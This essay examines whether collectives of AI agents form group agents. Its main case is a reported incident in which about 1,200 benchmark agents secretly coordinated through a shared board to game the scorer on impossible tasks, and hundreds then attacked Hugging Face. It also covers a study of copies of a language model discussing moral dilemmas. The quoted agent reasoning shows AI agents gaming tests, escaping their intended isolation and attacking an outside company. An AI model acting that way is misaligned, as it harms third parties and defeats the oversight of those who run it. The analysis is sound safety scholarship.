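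A definition of agency can exclude a group whose members have vetoes, even when the group's behaviour is easy to predict. Jørgensen and colleagues allow for different ideas of rationality but give every agent a single utility function, and John and David's choices over the full menu need two. To test whether a real group is like them, we could offer it a swap and, on a different occasion, the reverse swap, each with a small bonus like the free olives. We could then repeat the offers, raising the bonus slightly each time. Unlike a group with one utility function, John and David would keep refusing both swaps until the bonus was large enough to win over the man who would otherwise lose.

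## Do collectives of AI systems have goals of their own?

An actor and a critic can together behave like one agent that seeks reward, although neither program has that goal. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that many AI systems, each about as capable as a person, might similarly form "Group Agents", such as a company with no human staff. Following List and Pettit, they say that such a group may have representations and motives distinct from its members'. Somebody might design the group, or it might grow out of a market where AI systems provide each other services.

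Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute that we shouldn't expect sets of AI systems to turn into single utility maximisers. There is no standard way to combine several agents' utilities, and rational agents may fail to reach even a Pareto-efficient outcome. Some of this disunity is useful, since a person might want one system to propose a plan and a rival to criticise it. Drexler also points out that someone dealing with several agents can choose which to talk to, and that this choice disappears if we model them as one.

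The last point shows that a single-agent model leaves something out, but the group could still be an agent. A firm may have goals even if two of its departments give a customer different answers. Drexler claims only that a set of AI systems need not become an agent, which is compatible with Genewein and colleagues' claim that it could. He also thought that harmful agent-like behaviour might emerge without anyone intending it. To get further, we need to look at what a large group of AI systems has done.

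### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages on a shared board. By 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

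Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed how this happened. Two of them work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their evidence includes the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. When we say below that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, we mean that it expressed this in its written reasoning.

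An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. Many agents on the board had such tasks and were trying to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway. The first message on the main board was a request for help with an impossible task. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent shared its notes, and the second began assigning work to others. While it was active, this coordinator sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Other agents often passed on parts of their assignments, so 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originally came from the coordinator.

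The agents also developed rules for shared resources. An agent could be the "owner" of a file, and could post HOLD, STOP or VETO to keep others from acting. In one case, a shared file vanished and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to replace the file, because only the owner was supposed to do so. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

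At other times the rules failed. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that somebody had changed shared work despite its HOLD.

John and David's waiter changes the pizza only after both men have answered. On the board, silence counted as consent, so an agent that didn't read a message in time lost its chance to veto the step. The absence of a veto is therefore weak evidence that a step left no agent worse off.

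### What the agents expected from the attack

Once some agents had shown that an attack on Hugging Face could work, hundreds of others dropped what they were doing and joined in. Of the 533 agents active on the board during this period, over 90% took part. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could give several, and these were some of them:

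| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Get resources or access that the group could share | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Help peers, strengthen the group or return a favour | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels in detail, so small differences between the numbers mean little. But the general pattern suggests that most agents expected to learn something useful for their own tasks. Sharing what they learned would help the others too. Joining the attack could therefore have been a Pareto improvement within the group, according to the agents' own beliefs.

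Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a general way to get the answers to their tasks without solving them. They didn't rely on this method because they thought the scorer would read their records and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have passed straight away.

The agents agreed to the attack because they shared a mistaken belief about the scorer, whereas the two gentlemen agreed to their duel because their beliefs conflicted. The no-betting condition would not count against the attack, since a single belief made it look worthwhile to all the agents.

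Hugging Face had not agreed to the attack. Like the pizzerias' cartel, the attack could be an improvement only for those who took part. Many of the agents recognised that it was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. At least one decided that it was malicious and stayed out. Another took part but avoided actions that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines. In a separate case, an agent asked the board whether it could email an outside researcher to ask for access to some data. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied. Such restraint was rare. One agent that knew the attack was out of scope reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

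### Agents that risked their own task

Some experiments that could help the group required an agent to risk crashing or losing any chance of passing its own task. Several agents volunteered, and some of them crashed or ended their own runs.

Whether this was a Pareto-improving step depends on what the volunteer wanted. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing its task, and volunteering for an experiment would reduce this to zero. The results would raise the chances of 300 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each, adding 0.3 passes on average. If the agent cares only about its own task, it loses by volunteering. It gains if it values another agent's pass more than one-sixth as much as its own, since 0.05 is one-sixth of 0.3.

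If the agent's own chance is already zero, it loses nothing by running the experiment and the others benefit, so the experiment is a Pareto improvement even if the agent doesn't care about them. Recruiters on the board seem to have relied on this. They looked for agents that had little budget left or thought the scorer would reject them whatever they did. One agent with a very large remaining budget was still willing to end its run early, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

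An agent whose run ends with the experiment can't collect a later favour, but it might also help in order to return an earlier one, or to keep to an arrangement that benefits everybody on average. If the agents had agreed at the start that whoever ended up in a hopeless position would run the experiments, each might have expected to gain, since none yet knew who that would be. Wijk and colleagues describe no such agreement, and the promises they report came from agents that already knew their position.

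One of these agents, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing to lose, that the information would "save hundreds", and that it should keep its word. KAM1196A wrote that it was somewhat reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but that fairness and the larger expected total were reasons to go ahead. It had also written, "We should obey collective", and it apparently ran the experiment.

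In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) warns against calling this altruism. On his reading, the agent compared the expected value of its own run with the value of the information to a larger group, and gave the second as its reason to proceed. This doesn't require the agent to have felt any solidarity. He also treats the written reasoning as a record of the agent's stated reasons, which may not have caused its behaviour.

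KAM1196A's decision to take the risk doesn't by itself show that it valued the group's success, just as the absence of a veto didn't show that every EU government preferred the sanctions package. The written reasons and the refusals give us some independent evidence. For example, the agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared to try a more ambitious version at the end of its own run. It then estimated that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit, and cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting its answer. This agent had helped the group when it had little to lose, but it wouldn't give up much for the group's success.

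### Copies, persuasion and training

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. If every copy tends to look for a way to cheat when given an impossible task, hundreds of copies will do so at once, and we don't need a group goal to explain it.

This probably explains much of the agreement about aims, but not the division of labour. Agents with the same dispositions did different jobs because they had received different messages. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. Being copies may also have made cooperation easier. If John were certain that David would reason exactly as he did, he might conclude that they would both stay for the washing-up or both leave, and that staying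 was better. This would limit Drexler's point about inefficiency, although an agent would still need some reason to believe that the others thought as it did.

Ideally, we would compare these agents with copies that had the same tasks but never found the board. The investigation covered only agents that used the board, and most of them had impossible tasks, which gave them more reason than others to go looking.

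Persuasion is another possible explanation, since recruiters pressured some agents, including KAM1196A. Pressure explains some of the individual sacrifices better than it explains the move of hundreds of agents to a new project. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the table mentioned an assignment as a reason for joining the attack, and many seem to have joined because they saw that others had made progress.

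The agents' training may matter more. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board much like instructions. If so, an agent that wrote about helping "the collective" might have been following a habit from training, and might have helped with a project that was useless to everyone. Nobody has reported testing this with the internal model. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the model themselves, and their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

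Their report has other limits that make it harder to judge how united the group was. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, too little time to read the roughly 1,300 very long records they had, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. It made mistakes, often accepted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and may have made the group seem better coordinated than it was. It is also one of the models that took part in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

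Each of these explanations is compatible with a group agent. A company also hires people with similar skills, trains them to cooperate and tells them what to do. The explanations matter because they show how much of the agents' behaviour we could predict from each agent's dispositions and the messages it read.

### When copies of one model discuss a dilemma

A smaller experiment allows a cleaner comparison between a model alone and the same model in a group. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six language models a series of moral dilemmas. In some, the choice was whether to harm one person directly to help a larger number, for example by pushing someone to their death to save five others. In others, the harm was less direct, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several.

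Each model first rated how acceptable the harmful act was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. Afterwards, each copy privately gave a final rating.

Overall, the groups rated the harmful acts as more acceptable than the single models did. The estimated effect was 0.31 on a logarithmic scale, so being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given level by about 1.36. For dilemmas about direct personal harm, the estimate was 0.594, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was impersonal. The estimates for each model ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, where the effect was significant only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma 3.

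So we can't predict a group's judgement by asking one of its members beforehand, even when all the members are copies. But the result doesn't show that a group held a view its members lacked, because the members changed their ratings during the discussion. In the discursive dilemma, by contrast, the tenure committee could reach a conclusion that its members still rejected.

Being in a group may not be the only cause either. A model in a group reads and writes much more about the dilemma than a model that rates it once, and longer thought alone might change its answer. Comparing the groups with a single model that argues with itself for six rounds would help test this. Keshmirian and colleagues also found that the pattern of the shift varied between models. GPT-4.1, for instance, became more willing to break a moral rule when doing so had the best consequences. Earlier research had attributed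 a similar shift in human groups to greater attention to consequences alone. All six models are older than the ones in the Hugging Face attack, so the sizes of these effects may differ in the newer models.

Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how far a group of identical models can achieve more than its members. The dilemmas show that such a group can judge differently from its members, though not necessarily better. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence of added ability, because the agents built on each other's work.

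### Three answers about the board

The evidence on the consistency standard is mixed. Wijk and colleagues don't describe the agents as trading in circles, but the agents duplicated work, overwrote each other's files and spent days on a problem they could have solved with the answers they already had. We can excuse the last failure, since the agents didn't know how the scorer worked. The conflicts over shared work are harder to excuse, because they wasted effort by the agents' own standards. Nobody offered the group a choice and later its reverse, so we can't check its preferences as we could with John and David.

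The goals standard requires a group to have goals and representations of its own, not just a common project. The board had something like both. It stored findings that later agents used, and its projects outlasted the agents that began them. The group could also correct a mistake. When some of the agents' machines restarted unexpectedly, agents first blamed a lack of memory. The group dropped that theory after other agents reported restarts on machines with enough memory.

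However, the group had no settled way to decide what it thought. Unlike a tenure committee, it had no list of members or rule for counting votes. Anyone who found the board could write on it, and one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody had wanted. Grinbaum says the collective amounts to "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". He means that the agents produced rules and commitments that later agents treated as reasons to act, but the collective had changing members and no unified procedure for making decisions. It therefore had authority over later agents in practice, even if it had no right to it.

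It is also doubtful that the board had a goal that none of its members had. The agents came to the board wanting to pass tasks that they couldn't complete properly, and the group's main project was to find a way for all of them to pass. This aim was wider than each agent's original one, but many agents adopted it for themselves, so we don't need to attribute it to anything beyond them. By contrast, Sugden's friends go to pubs as a group although each of them prefers wine bars.

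A stricter philosopher might say that the board had goals only figuratively. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes such an argument by Manuel Velasquez, who holds that people's intentions literally exist in their conscious minds, while a corporation only behaves as if it had intentions. This argument separates a group from its members less sharply when the members are AI agents, because if intentions require consciousness and the agents aren't conscious, then each agent also has goals only figuratively.

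The board seems to do better on the predictive standard. If we treat it as one agent trying to beat the scorer, we can predict that it will put most of its effort into whichever route looks most promising, and it did so when the attack began to work. But we would predict nearly the same behavior if we assumed that each agent separately wanted information about the scorer and read the latest messages. To choose between these models, we would need an intervention for which they predict different results.

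The closest thing to a causal test came early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Activity fell sharply, but we can learn little from this about whether the group depended on its coordinators, because so many other agents stopped with them. The handover from the first agent to its successor is more informative, since the work continued under a different agent. A causal test would also require changing the circumstances, for example by telling the agents truthfully how the scorer worked, and seeing whether the whole group changed course as a single agent with that goal would.

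### The coordinator and the responsibility

The agent that took over the first agent's notes directed only part of the group's work, though it is the obvious candidate for leader. It handed out hundreds of assignments and started several projects, but other agents handed out about 90% of the assignments during its active periods. It also wasn't the main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. It sent some assignments for the attack to look for a connection to the test tasks, and apparently dropped the effort when the agents found none.

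Grinbaum compares the case to an ancient Jewish story about 200 angels who plan to come down to Earth and take human wives. Their leader fears that the others will back out and leave him to take the punishment alone, so they all swear an oath on Mount Hermon. His leadership alone had not committed them to the plan. Wijk and colleagues found no comparable moment on the board. The agents formed a group gradually, by answering requests, copying rules and accepting work. Grinbaum argues that the most visible leader need not be the author of what the group does, though people who tell the story afterwards may want a founder or a ringleader.

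Shutting down the busiest coordinator might have slowed the agents, but others were already doing the same job. Testing each model alone would have missed part of the problem, because an agent's behaviour depended on what it found on the board. Based on their work on moral dilemmas, Keshmirian and colleagues also recommend that developers test groups as well as single models.

Attributing a goal to the group doesn't settle who should be held responsible for the damage. Fourie separates moral agency from legal agency, which is the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting. A corporation has legal agency because the law lets it own property, make contracts and be sued, whether or not it is also a moral agent. In principle, the law could treat an AI system the same way. The board had no property, no fixed members and no one to represent it in court, so a claim against it would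 have compensated no one.

Grinbaum fears that calling the agents a "rogue collective" will draw attention away from the people who designed, ran and supervised them. OpenAI chose to run tens of thousands of agents at once, gave some of them enough budget to work for days, and unintentionally included impossible tasks among those it set them. The agents' cooperation may have been hard to foresee in detail. But even if we count the board as an agent, people at OpenAI made those decisions, and they can explain them and make different ones next time.
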